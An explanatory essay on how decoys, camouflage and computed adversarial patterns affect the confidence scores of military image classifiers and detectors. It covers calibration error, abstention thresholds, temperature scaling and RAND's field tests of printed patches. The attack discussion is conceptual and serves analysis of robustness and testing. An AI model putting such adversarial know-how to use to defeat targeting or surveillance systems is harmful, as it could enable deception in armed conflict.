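# Confident errors under deception: decoys, camouflage and adversarial patterns against military image classifiers

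## What a classifier's confidence means and how it is tested

A military image classifier is a program that takes an image from a drone, satellite or radar and names the object in it, such as a tank, truck or missile launcher. Most current classifiers are neural networks that output a confidence score between 0 and 1 with each label. Operators can use that score to choose which identifications to act on and which to hand to an analyst. An enemy can try to make those choices go wrong by setting out inflatable vehicles, hanging nets, or painting a vehicle with a pattern computed to mislead the network. How far operators can trust the score under such deception depends partly on what it meant without deception and how it was tested.

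A classifier's confidence can be badly wrong even when no enemy is trying to deceive it. In 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described one such failure in an experimental target recogniser, which Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first processed images from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Its accuracy on the new data was "maybe about 25 percent", but its confidence was about 90%. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

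Nobody had hidden a missile or planted a fake one. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the case can't show which change caused the failure, and Simpson gives round figures with no sample size. Defense One also took the result as a reminder that an adversary could spoof such a system. That inference goes beyond the case, because the new viewing angle was not chosen to deceive the classifier.

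Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting and intelligence platform, identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy falls below 30%. Air Force Times repeated these Pentagon figures in 2026 from an earlier Bloomberg report. The figures don't cover Maven's confidence. Low accuracy is a smaller problem if confidence falls with it, because a confidence of 0.3 in bad weather would warn the operator that an identification may be wrong. If confidence stays at 0.9, Maven has the fault that Simpson described.

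### From raw scores to confidence

The last layer of a classification network produces one real number for each class it knows. These numbers are the logits, and they can take any value, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into something that looks like a set of probabilities. For logits $z_1, \dots, z_k$ the share of class $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} \exp(z_j)}$$

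The network's label is the class with the largest share, and its confidence is that share. If the classes tank, truck and launcher have logits 4, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives shares of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so the network labels the image "tank" with a confidence of 0.94.

The confidence depends only on the differences between logits. Subtracting 10 from each gives −6, −9 and −10, and the confidence is still 0.94. A picture that matches every class poorly can therefore get the same score as one that matches "tank" well, if "tank" leads by the same margins. The shares must also add up to 1, so the classifier cannot output "none of these" unless the designers add such a class. Penso (2025) notes in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* that softmax output has the mathematical form of a distribution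 but is not necessarily the true one.

Scale matters too. Double the original logits to 8, 2 and 0 and the label stays "tank", but the confidence climbs to 0.997. Ordinary training rewards exactly this. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the share that the network gives to the correct class, and the doubling cuts it from 0.066 to 0.003 on a picture the network already had right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, offered this as an explanation for the overconfidence they measured: once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, higher confidence lowers the loss further. In one of their runs, errors on test images fell from 29% to 27% during a stretch of training in which the loss on those same images was getting worse. The network was learning better labels and worse probabilities at the same time. (The standard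 repair, temperature scaling, divides all logits by a single number fitted on held-out data.)

### Calibration and its error

A confidence of 0.9 is useful if answers at 0.9 are right about nine times in ten. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

where $Y$ is the true label, $\hat{Y}$ the network's label and $\hat{P}$ its confidence. The probability runs over a particular distribution of images and labels. Calibration is thus a property of a network together with a body of data, and the same network can have it on one set of pictures and lack it on another.

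Testers cannot check the equation at every value of $p$ with finitely many pictures, so they sort the answers into groups of similar confidence, usually called bins, and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. Perfect calibration gives the diagonal, and points below the diagonal mean overconfidence. The diagram does not show how many answers each group holds. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses it into one number and does weight the groups by size:

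$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the $m$-th group, $|B_m|$ the number of answers in it and $n$ the number of answers overall. Suppose a recogniser labels 200 pictures of vehicles:

| Answers in group | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
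| 60 | 0.75 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 40 | 0.55 | 14 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.040 |

The last column sums to an ECE of 0.08. The recogniser is overconfident in the top and bottom rows and slightly underconfident in the middle one, but ECE does not distinguish between the two. The maximum calibration error, a stricter measure, is the largest gap, here 0.20.

If Simpson's 90% was the average confidence, the Air Force program had an ECE of at least 65% on the new data, however one groups the answers. Guo and colleagues found ECE values mostly between 4% and 10% for the networks of 2017, and 16.5% for the worst image classifier they tested.

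Some newer networks are underconfident rather than overconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested newer designs on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and found them underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.094, mostly because its scores were too low. On a second, freshly collected set of photographs, the ECE of the older designs rose by 0.016 to 0.051, while that of the newer ones fell by 0.022 to 0.037. The newer designs' ECE fell because their accuracy dropped relative to their confidence, which had been too low, so a better ECE can result from more mistakes.

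ECE has other weaknesses that matter for deception. A recogniser that outputs 0.5 for every picture in an evenly split two-class test is perfectly calibrated but useless. Averaging can also hide rare failures. For example, a recogniser might score 980 real vehicles and 20 decoys all at 0.95, label 931 of the vehicles correctly and call every decoy a tank. Its accuracy would be 0.931 and its ECE 0.019, a very good figure despite its failure on every decoy. Similarly, *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) notes that scores tend to be too high for unusual inputs and too low for common ones, and that these errors cancel when both kinds of input fall in the same group.

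Measuring calibration also requires many labelled images. Lane, of the British defence company QinetiQ, reports that even the better versions of ECE need at least 500 labelled samples to reliably detect a calibration error of 10%, and 10,000 to detect one of 2%. Defense One noted that photographs of Chinese or Russian missiles from many angles are hard to find, so a military tester may struggle to collect even 500 for a given type of target. Operators also can't simply measure calibration in the field, because the true labels are missing there. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) points out that a detector's outputs on unlabelled data do not in general determine its performance without assumptions about how the new data differ from the old.

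### Detectors and the objects they never report

The discussion so far assumes that the image has already been cropped to a vehicle and only needs to be classified. In the field, software usually has to find the vehicle as well. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of recognition in radar images, splits the task into detection, which locates possible targets in a large scene, and classification, which names them. An object detector of the kind common in camera systems does both in one pass. It scores many candidate regions, draws boxes around some of them, and reports only the boxes whose score exceeds a detection threshold.

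A classifier gives one answer per picture, with a confidence, while a detector may report hundreds of boxes or none. Testers can still compute an ECE for a detector by treating each box as an answer. They count it as right if it overlaps enough with the box around a real object of the same class, often by at least half of the area the two boxes cover together. But Lane observes that a missed object has no confidence, because it has no box.

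Suppose a test area holds 100 vehicles, 55 of them under nets. The detector reports 50 boxes at 0.9 confidence, and 45 of those are on the uncovered vehicles. Since 90% of the boxes are correct, the ECE is zero. But the detector has missed all 55 netted vehicles, and the ECE doesn't count missed vehicles. Some of them may have had candidate scores of 0.1 or 0.2, too low to be shown to the operator. An engineer could recover those by lowering the threshold, but this would also produce many false alarms.

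Testers choose the threshold using benign data. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment in which Oksuz and colleagues set a threshold for each class on data from the training distribution, then ran a detector on a different collection of road scenes. At those thresholds, most of the detector's errors were misses, even though no one was trying to hide anything from it.

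Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025), in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, try to estimate the probability that a region of an image is empty. They argue that conventional detectors give no probability for areas where they report nothing, and that calibration work mostly ignores missed objects. Their network estimates $\Lambda(A)$, the expected number of objects centred in any region $A$ of the image. Under their statistical model (a Poisson process), the probability that no object is centred in the region is $\exp(-\Lambda(A))$, so an expected count of 0.1 gives a 90% chance that the region is empty. They report that these estimates are well calibrated, with tests on street, indoor and drone images. This is a real gain for self-driving cars, but it may help less against a good camouflage net, because $\Lambda(A)$ also comes from the pixels, and making a vehicle look like a hedge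 would presumably lower it.

### Withholding an answer

A system can also decline to answer. Chow worked out the basic rule in 1970, according to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026). When abstaining carries a penalty, the best policy is to answer only above some level of confidence. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a thesis, defines a selective classifier as a classifier plus a scoring function that abstains when the score falls below a threshold $\tau$. The simplest scoring function is the softmax confidence.

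Coverage is the share of cases that get an answer, and selective risk is the error rate among those. In the table of 200 pictures above, answering every case gives 48 errors, or 24%. With $\tau$ at 0.7, and assuming the three groups don't overlap, the system answers 160 cases and gets 22 wrong, or about 14%. With $\tau$ at 0.9, it answers 100 and gets 10 wrong. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which applies the method to identifying molecules, suggests keeping withheld cases as weaker candidates for an expert to review. A military system could likewise pass them to an analyst.

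A system can have both a detection threshold, below which it reports nothing, and an abstention threshold, below which it passes a reported object to a person. If these are set at 0.3 and 0.7, an analyst has to review an object scored at 0.5, but nobody reviews one scored at 0.2 because the system never reports it.

Abstention works only if wrong answers tend to get lower confidence scores than right ones. If the Air Force program's scores all clustered near 0.9, rejecting answers that scored below 0.8 would have kept nearly all of them, including the three in four that were wrong.

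### Deceptions and outcomes

A decoy is a false object made to pass for a real target, such as an inflatable tank. Camouflage covers a real object with nets, paint or canvas, either to hide it or to make it look like something else. Computed attacks use a neural network, either the target system's own or a stand-in, to search for changes that make that network err. A change made directly to the image file is called an adversarial perturbation. It is often too small for a person to notice, and making it requires some access to the data. An adversarial pattern is a change printed on a patch or painted on a vehicle for a camera to photograph.

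Each of these can end in a confident wrong label, in a low-confidence answer, or in a silent miss, where a real object stays below the detection threshold and the system reports nothing. With the thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7 from above, invented examples look like this:

| | Confident wrong label | Low-confidence answer | Silent miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decoy** | Inflatable comes out as "tank" at 0.95 | Inflatable comes out as "tank" at 0.45; an analyst looks | Cannot occur: there is no real object to miss |
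| **Camouflage** | Launcher under canvas comes out as "truck" at 0.9 | Netted launcher comes out as "launcher" at 0.4; an analyst looks | Net keeps every box on the launcher below 0.3 |
| **Computed perturbation or pattern** | Tank comes out as "car" at 0.99 | Tank comes out as "car" at 0.5; an analyst looks | Pattern keeps every box on the tank below 0.3 |

A defender should prefer the outcome in the middle column, because abstention catches it. A confident wrong label passes the abstention threshold, and a silent miss is never checked against it. Calibration tests can detect a confident wrong label if the test set contains the deception, but they cannot detect a silent miss.

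The deceiver's goal differs by row. A decoy works only if the system reports it, so its maker needs a high score. Radar engineers already know a milder form of this problem from confusers, which are objects that resemble a target but belong to none of the classes the system should report. A decoy is a confuser built on purpose. *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (2025) cites a training method by Dhamija and colleagues meant to reduce confident misclassification of confusers.

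The user of a camouflage net, by contrast, wants the score to be as low as possible. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. This fits the silent-miss column, but he gave no scores that would distinguish misses from doubtful answers.

Computed attacks can aim at any cell in their row and can push confidence above its normal level. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) measured how often a clean picture had higher confidence than an attacked one, across 14 networks. If the attack didn't affect confidence, the figure would be 50%. When the attack could shift each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels, the figure was 2.3%, so a rule that rejects low-confidence pictures would have rejected the clean ones first.

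The type of software tested also limits which outcomes an experiment can produce. A plain classifier has to label every cropped picture of a vehicle it is given, so it can produce confident errors and doubtful answers but not silent misses, which are possible only when the software has to find the vehicle itself.

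## The view that calibration on benign data says nothing about a deceiver

Testers measure a classifier's calibration on pictures that no enemy has chosen or altered. On one view, the result is no guide to how the classifier will behave when someone tries to fool it, because calibration is an average over one distribution of inputs and a deceiver supplies inputs from another. A classifier with an expected calibration error of zero on benign data could therefore be wrong every time it reports 0.95 confidence on inputs the enemy controls.

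Ian Goodfellow, the machine-learning researcher who coined the term "adversarial examples", has made the general case most fully. His 2018 talk to security researchers, *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, has a slide headed "Security Requires Moving Beyond I.I.D." The abbreviation stands for "independent and identically distributed", which means that testers draw each picture separately and from the same source as the training pictures. An attacker breaks the first condition by repeating whatever works and the second by showing the classifier unusual things. In *A Research Agenda* (2019), Goodfellow called the distribution of ordinary inputs $p_{\text{data}}$ and the attacker's $p_{\text{adv}}$. He concluded that any fixed model "will always be a 'sitting duck'" once an attacker has found a weak point.

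Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, warned that a model's failures need not be "obvious from measuring error on held out data". Their warning is about error rates, but it extends easily to calibration. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) wrote of a related kind of guarantee, "Calibrate on one distribution, and the certificate is valid only on that distribution." The standard methods for correcting calibration have the same limit, since Guo and colleagues assumed that training, validation and test data all come from one distribution. That assumption often fails even without an enemy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large earlier comparison in which accuracy and calibration both got worse as the data moved away from the training distribution.

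None of these researchers claims that calibration on benign data is completely uninformative about a deceiver. In a passage of the 2018 paper that sets out his own position, Goodfellow called it unrealistically optimistic to assume that an attacker is never present, and unrealistically pessimistic to assume that one always is. He pointed to a comparison in which a defended image classifier did worse than an undefended one on ordinary pictures but better on attacked ones, so the defence was worth having only if attacks made up at least 7.1% of the inputs. On that reasoning, a benign test still applies to the pictures that the enemy leaves alone, although the operator isn't told which ones those are.

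### Choosing cases without changing them

Suppose a recogniser gives 10,000 answers at a confidence of 0.95 on benign data, and 500 of them are wrong. Its calibration at that level is perfect. Suppose also that all 500 errors are images of fuel trucks parked beside a wall in low evening sun, which the recogniser labels "launcher". An enemy who wants false reports of launchers can park fuel trucks beside walls and wait for evening, without altering any pixels. If the recogniser then sees only those conditions, its confidence is still 0.95 but its accuracy is 0, so its ECE rises from 0 to 0.95.

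Gilmer and colleagues described the computer version of this, which they call the test set attack: the attacker feeds ordinary test pictures to the classifier until it gets one wrong. Every defence they surveyed was open to this attack because each made some errors on ordinary pictures. Goodfellow calculated the total error rate if the attacker then repeats the mistake. A classifier with an error rate of $r$ makes its first mistake after $1/r$ pictures on average. At an error rate of 2% that is 50 pictures, so an attacker with 10,000 tries can repeat the error on the remaining 9,950, which brings the total error rate to 99.51%. To keep the total down to 5% over the same 10,000 tries, the classifier could err only about once in 10,000 pictures.

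In this calculation, withholding doubtful answers lowers $r$ and makes the attacker search for longer, but the search still succeeds unless $r$ is exactly zero. Calibration also gives a rough estimate of how long the search will take. One in 20 of the answers that the recogniser above gives at 0.95 confidence is wrong, so an attacker will need about 20 such answers to find a confident mistake.

Goodfellow meant these as toy examples, and the arithmetic holds only if the attacker can submit the same file again. Two pictures of a truck beside a wall are never quite the same. An enemy in the field needs a mistake that recurs despite small changes of angle and light, and some of the 500 may not recur under those changes.

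People do find mistakes of the sturdier kind without any expertise. Gilmer and colleagues searched Twitter for pictures that had fooled "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. Users had fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. The search didn't count failed attempts, so it can't show how hard the successes were to find. But the users succeeded without access to the model or its training data.

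### How much selection can do

The selection example works only because the 500 bad cases become much more common than they were in the test. If something keeps that increase small, calibration on benign data does limit the damage.

Take only the answers that a calibrated classifier gives at confidence $p$. Let $P(x)$ be the share of case $x$ among them in the benign test and $Q(x)$ its share in the field. Let $e(x)$ be 1 if the answer to $x$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. Calibration means that the benign error rate, $\sum_x P(x)\,e(x)$, equals $1-p$. Now suppose that no case becomes more than $M$ times as common, so that $Q(x) \le M\,P(x)$ for every $x$. Then the error rate in the field satisfies

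$$\sum_x Q(x)\,e(x) \;\le\; M \sum_x P(x)\,e(x) \;=\; M(1-p)$$

At a confidence of 0.95 and $M = 4$, the limit is 20%, so the 500 bad cases can become at most 2,000 out of 10,000. At $M = 20$ they can become all 10,000, as in the selection example, so there is no limit.

| Confidence | Benign error rate | Limit at M = 2 | Limit at M = 4 | Limit at M = 20 | M at which the limit disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
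| 0.80 | 20% | 40% | 80% | none | 5 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 10% | 20% | none | 20 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 2% | 4% | 20% | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2% | 1,000 |

So the claim that benign calibration is uninformative is too strong for an enemy who can only select. If a recogniser is right 99.9% of the time when it reports 0.999 confidence, its error rate at that confidence would be at most 2% even if the enemy made bad conditions 20 times as common ($M = 20$). But 99.9% accuracy is hard to establish by testing. A tester who finds no errors in 500 independent answers can rule out only error rates above about 0.6% at the usual 5% significance level, which raises the limit to 12% for the same $M$.

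Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, reach the same limit in a different way. They measure how badly a model can do on any subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data, which is its average loss over the worst $\alpha$ of cases. Setting $M = 1/\alpha$ turns their measure into the one above. For $\alpha = 1/4$, the worst 2,500 of the 10,000 answers include all 500 errors, which again makes 20%. They had groups of people in mind, and a tester can look up the size of the smallest such group. In one set of data on doses of a blood thinner, the rarest combination of race and an age of 50 or over made up 5%. A tester of military classifiers has no such figure for the places where an enemy will choose to park.

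Their method also lets the tester define subpopulations by attributes, such as age, instead of by individual cases. This matters for deception because an enemy chooses conditions, not finished photographs. The selection example assumed conditions in which every answer at 0.95 is wrong. If the 500 errors are instead scattered, and the recogniser is wrong only 30% of the time in the worst conditions the enemy can recreate, then selection alone gives the enemy an error rate of 30%, however large $M$ is.

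However, $M$ can exceed the overall change in how common a case is, because it measures how much more common the case becomes among answers with the same confidence. If half of all answers scored 0.95 in the test but only a tenth do in the field, a case that has become four times as common overall can be 20 times as common among the answers at 0.95.

To use the limit, a tester has to know $M$, an upper bound on the ratio $Q(x)/P(x)$, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, note that existing guarantees of this kind hold in deployment only if the data there are interchangeable with the calibration data, or if the tester knows the ratio exactly. Their method works with an estimated ratio but adds an error term. Estimating the ratio for a deception would require pictures of it, though, and a tester may have none until the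 enemy has used it.

### Inputs that never occur in benign data

The limit can fail for altered inputs, because no finite $M$ satisfies the condition if a case occurs in the field but never in the benign data. MIT Technology Review's *Military artificial intelligence can be easily and dangerously fooled* (2019) describes a model turtle that Anish Athalye and three others at MIT designed and 3D-printed. It looks normal to a person, but one image recogniser labelled it "rifle" as it turned through a full circle. No ordinary collection of turtle pictures contains this turtle, so the recogniser could be perfectly calibrated on such a collection without that calibration limiting its errors on this turtle.

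The same holds for a tank with a computed pattern on its sides, and for an inflatable of a type missing from the test set. (If the test set contains a few such inflatables, an enemy who sets out many more again raises a finite $M$.) Hava Siegelmann, who managed a programme on these attacks at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told MIT Technology Review that they could be devastating in war because people cannot identify them. "It's like we're blind," she said. Her remark applies better to the turtle than to an inflatable tank, which an analyst may well recognise on a closer look.

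A guarantee against altered inputs requires a different kind of analysis. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) proposes an upper bound on a classifier's calibration error under attack. Certificates of this kind have limits. In his 2018 talk, Goodfellow pointed out that the accuracy certificates then available covered only one kind of change to the input, up to a set size.

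### Temperature scaling and errors that stay put

The usual repair for bad calibration supplies a further argument for the view. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ before the softmax, so that the confidence becomes

$$\hat{q} = \max_i \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A $T$ above 1 lowers the confidence and a $T$ below 1 raises it. With logits of 4, 1 and 0 for tank, truck and launcher, the unscaled confidence in "tank" is 0.94. Setting $T = 2$ halves the logits to 2, 0.5 and 0, which lowers the confidence to 0.74. Engineers choose $T$ by trying values on held-out labelled pictures and keeping the one with the lowest loss.

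Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one positive number, reduced the ECE of the worst-calibrated image classifier that Guo and colleagues tested from 16.5% to 1.3%. It changed none of the labels, because dividing by a positive number cannot change which logit is largest. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved that no other linear rescaling of the logits is guaranteed to preserve the labels, and they describe temperature scaling as the most popular method for calibrating classifiers.

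They also describe a problem that matters where labelled pictures are scarce. If the classifier happens to get every held-out picture right, the loss keeps falling as $T$ shrinks towards zero, and the intended repair pushes every confidence towards 1. This could easily happen with a small set of missile photographs.

Now compare the classifier before and after scaling. The two versions have very different ECEs on benign data, but they give the same label to every possible picture, including every picture of a disguised tank. A deception that makes the first version call a tank a car makes the second do so too. The improvement in calibration has not removed a single error, so a buyer who picks the system with the lower benign ECE has learned nothing from that figure about which one is easier to mislead. (The argument covers labels only. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) studies attacks that shift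 the confidence and leave the label alone.)

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, report an experiment that seems at first to contradict this. They used a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. An attack that swaps words for similar ones cut its accuracy from 89% to about 20%. They then divided the classifier's logits by a very small $T$, which pushed nearly every confidence close to 1 but did not change the label it gave any particular review. When they ran the same attack again, accuracy fell only to 59%.

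The difference was in the attack's search, which tries a word and checks whether the confidence changes. A confidence stuck near 1 barely changes. Raina and colleagues then let the attacker rescale the logits on a copy of the classifier, search there, and use the resulting texts on the original. Accuracy returned to about 20%. An attacker who doesn't know to rescale the logits may do worse against a badly calibrated classifier than against a well-calibrated one, but an adaptive attacker who can obtain the logits gets the old result. Film reviews are very different from images of tanks, but the invariance follows from the formula and so holds for images too.

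### What a fixed threshold adds

But operators don't act on labels alone. If they act only on answers above a fixed confidence, scaling changes which wrong answers they act on, even though it changes no label.

With two classes, the confidence depends only on the margin, the lead of the larger logit over the smaller. To reach a threshold $\tau$, a wrong label needs a margin of at least

$$T \ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$$

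With two classes and a threshold of 0.9, the wrong label passes if its logit leads by at least 2.2 at $T = 1$, or 4.4 at $T = 2$. A disguise that gives the wrong label a lead of 3 scores 0.95 on the unscaled classifier and passes. On the scaled one it scores 0.82 and goes to an analyst. The figures differ with more classes, but raising $T$ never raises the top score, so it never lets additional wrong answers through. Goodfellow's position in 2018 supports the reply, since he would choose, for security, the model with lower confidence on its mistakes when two models have the same volume of errors.

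The scaled classifier also withholds more correct answers. An answer that scored 0.9 before scaling scores 0.75 at $T = 2$. If the operators find that too many good identifications now go to analysts and lower the threshold to 0.75, then with two classes the system accepts exactly the answers it accepted before scaling, and the attacker again needs a margin of only 2.2. The protection came from the stricter rule, so the operators could have had it without scaling by raising the threshold on the original scores to 0.99.

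Better calibration can also help the attacker. Hekler and colleagues found that some newer networks are underconfident, and correcting this requires a temperature $T$ below 1. At $T = 0.5$, a wrong label passes a confidence threshold of 0.9 with a logit lead of only 1.1.

How much a larger margin hinders an attacker depends on how far the attacker can raise the classifier's confidence in the wrong label. A vehicle under a hastily hung net may sit just past the boundary between two labels, where a larger margin would catch it. Computed changes to a digital image can often exceed even the larger margin by a wide amount, since they can push confidence above its normal level. More elaborate measures of doubt don't necessarily help either. Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, studied classifiers that report an uncertainty alongside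 the confidence, and showed that both can look normal when the answer is wrong.

### Audits and the data they rest on

Even if benign calibration is a weak guide, a buyer might still hope to detect problems by auditing the classifier's calibration on a carefully chosen reference set. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) tests how well such an audit works against a different adversary, a dishonest owner of the model. In the paper's example, a lender wants to turn away certain applicants without openly refusing them. The lender trains the model to still give these applicants the correct label, but with low confidence, so that the system abstains and sends them into a long review.

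In one experiment they did this to pictures of willows, which made up 1% of the data, in a classifier of everyday objects. Accuracy stayed at 84%, so an accuracy test would not have detected the change, but the ECE rose from 0.066 to 0.182. The audit computes the calibration error on the reference set and flags any group of answers whose confidence and accuracy differ by too much. A cryptographic proof shows that the scores come from the model actually in use.

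The audit worked as long as the reference set contained the tampered cases. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of them, detection got worse on every dataset they tried. They list this among the method's limitations, since calibration metrics "are not computed in uncovered areas" and deviations there go undetected.

A battlefield enemy doesn't retrain the model and usually wants high confidence in a wrong label, so the experiment doesn't measure how often an audit would miss a decoy. The coverage limit still applies, because it comes from how calibration error is computed. A reference set without netted launchers gives no calibration error for netted launchers. In the terms used above, those are the cases with no finite $M$.

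Adding a few pictures of each deception may not be enough. The lender's victims stood out because they were concentrated at an unusually low confidence, where the classifier gave few other answers. Decoys that score 0.95 would be hidden in the average for their group, like the 20 decoys among 980 real vehicles in the earlier example. An auditor would have to think of that kind of decoy in advance and compute the error for decoys separately.

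### What the enemy can find out

This leaves open how far a real enemy can shift the inputs. Goodfellow discussed the question using the example of an intruder who wears glasses with a computed pattern on the frames to fool a face recognition camera at the door of a guarded building. If the intruder can test the glasses only at the door, each failure risks arrest, so a low error rate is a real deterrent. But an intruder who can buy the same system, or train a similar one that makes the same mistakes, can test in private and bring only a pair that works.

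An army that wants to fool a drone's recogniser could be in either position. It normally sees only whether a strike follows, not the labels or the confidence, and it may lose a vehicle in each trial. With a captured drone, it could try hundreds of paint schemes in a hangar. The army also usually needs a particular mistake, such as "truck" for a launcher, and Goodfellow roughly estimates that requiring one specific wrong label divides the rate of useful errors by the number of classes. Even then, the scheme that worked best in the hangar has to work outdoors, at ranges and angles the drone's operator chooses.

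## The view that field conditions limit what a deceiver can do

Researchers at RAND, a US non-profit that does much of its work for the Pentagon, doubt that many attacks that work in private tests would work on a battlefield. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) argued that computed attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. Designing such an attack requires knowledge of the target system that an enemy often lacks, and using it requires physical control over the scene. Ordinary concealment is often cheaper and more effective.

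Zhang and colleagues built the argument around an imagined near-future search for a single high-value vehicle. One side searches with cameras, radar and intercepted signals. Software sorts the data, and people review whatever it reports. The other side wants the software to report nothing. Zhang and colleagues left decoys for future work, so their experiments bear mainly on missed detections and much less on confident false reports.

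### What the attacker has to know

The team measured how much knowing the network helps an attacker by attacking a small one trained on CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 tiny photographs of ten kinds of object. The network labelled 73% of unaltered pictures correctly. The attack calculates which direction of change in each pixel would increase the network's error, then shifts every pixel that way. An attacker without access to the network has to calculate these changes on a substitute network.

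| What the attacker has | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| The network itself (white-box) | 65 | 8% |
| Its training data and design | 63 | 10% |
| Its training data only | 57 | 16% |
| Its design only | 58 | 15% |
| Neither (black-box) | 55 | 18% |

Even the black-box attack left the network close to useless, with 18% accuracy compared with the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. Blurring the stand-in's training pictures, to imitate an enemy with a different camera, raised the network's accuracy only to 20%.

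This only weakly supports the part of RAND's case about the attacker's knowledge, because an attacker who knew nothing lost only 10 of 65 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 may be so uniform that any stand-in resembles the original, and an enemy without the training data would still have to collect and label its own. They also tried a defence in which the owner trains several networks on separate parts of the data and swaps in a fresh one after a theft. Three networks, each trained on a third of the data, kept only 10–12% accuracy under the black-box attack, compared with 18% for one network trained on all of it.

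### From the digital image to a moving vehicle

For the physical half of the case, the team filmed a Jeep with and without printed patches from a drone in the Californian desert, at heights up to 400 ft (about 120 m). They computed the patches on the same detectors they were testing, so the attacker had full knowledge of them. The details are in a companion paper by much of the same team, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*.

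They began by pasting patches into digital images. Mean average precision (mAP) rewards a detector for correctly placed and labelled boxes and penalises false ones, while mean average recall reflects how many of the real objects it finds. Both run from 0 to 1. With the larger of two patch sizes, the results were:

| Detector's training images | mAP, clean | mAP, patched | Recall, clean | Recall, patched |
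|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite scenes (xView) | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Cars seen from aircraft | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| A Humvee seen from a drone | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The Humvee detector still found almost as many vehicles with the patch as without it, although Zhang and colleagues summarise the result as detection falling to nearly zero. Its mAP did fall that far, but this must have been mainly because of false boxes, which Hartnett and colleagues saw in large numbers. Their method looks for patches that raise the detector's total error, which includes false boxes as well as misses. Someone trying to hide a Humvee would therefore consider the patch a failure even before printing it.

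The printed patches did far worse. Zhang and colleagues report that a patch on the roof made the detectors mistake the Jeep for two objects at about 100 ft. Higher up, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern and the effect stopped. Hartnett and colleagues, describing the same filming, could not find "a single frame in which the patches worked as intended". The two accounts are consistent if detecting the Jeep as two objects doesn't count as success, and it shouldn't when the goal is to hide the vehicle.

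Scale probably explains much of the failure. One pixel in the xView satellite images covers 0.3 m of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide would cover 48 m. The printed patch was 1.2 m wide, about 40 times too small in each direction. At xView's resolution, it would cover only four pixels by four. The patches were also sensitive to size, and shrinking one digitally to 89.5% of its original size removed its effect. Zhang and colleagues concluded from this that a working patch might have to be as large as a football field, which is too large for a moving vehicle.

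That conclusion applies to patches computed at the wrong scale. A designer who knows roughly how many pixels a roof will fill can compute a pattern for that size. Hartnett and colleagues tried only one attack method and computed only one patch to tolerate changes in size, though that patch did no better. Also, 100 ft is not a safe height in general, because the number of pixels on the roof also depends on the lens and sensor. A sharper camera at 400 ft would record more detail of both the Jeep and the patch.

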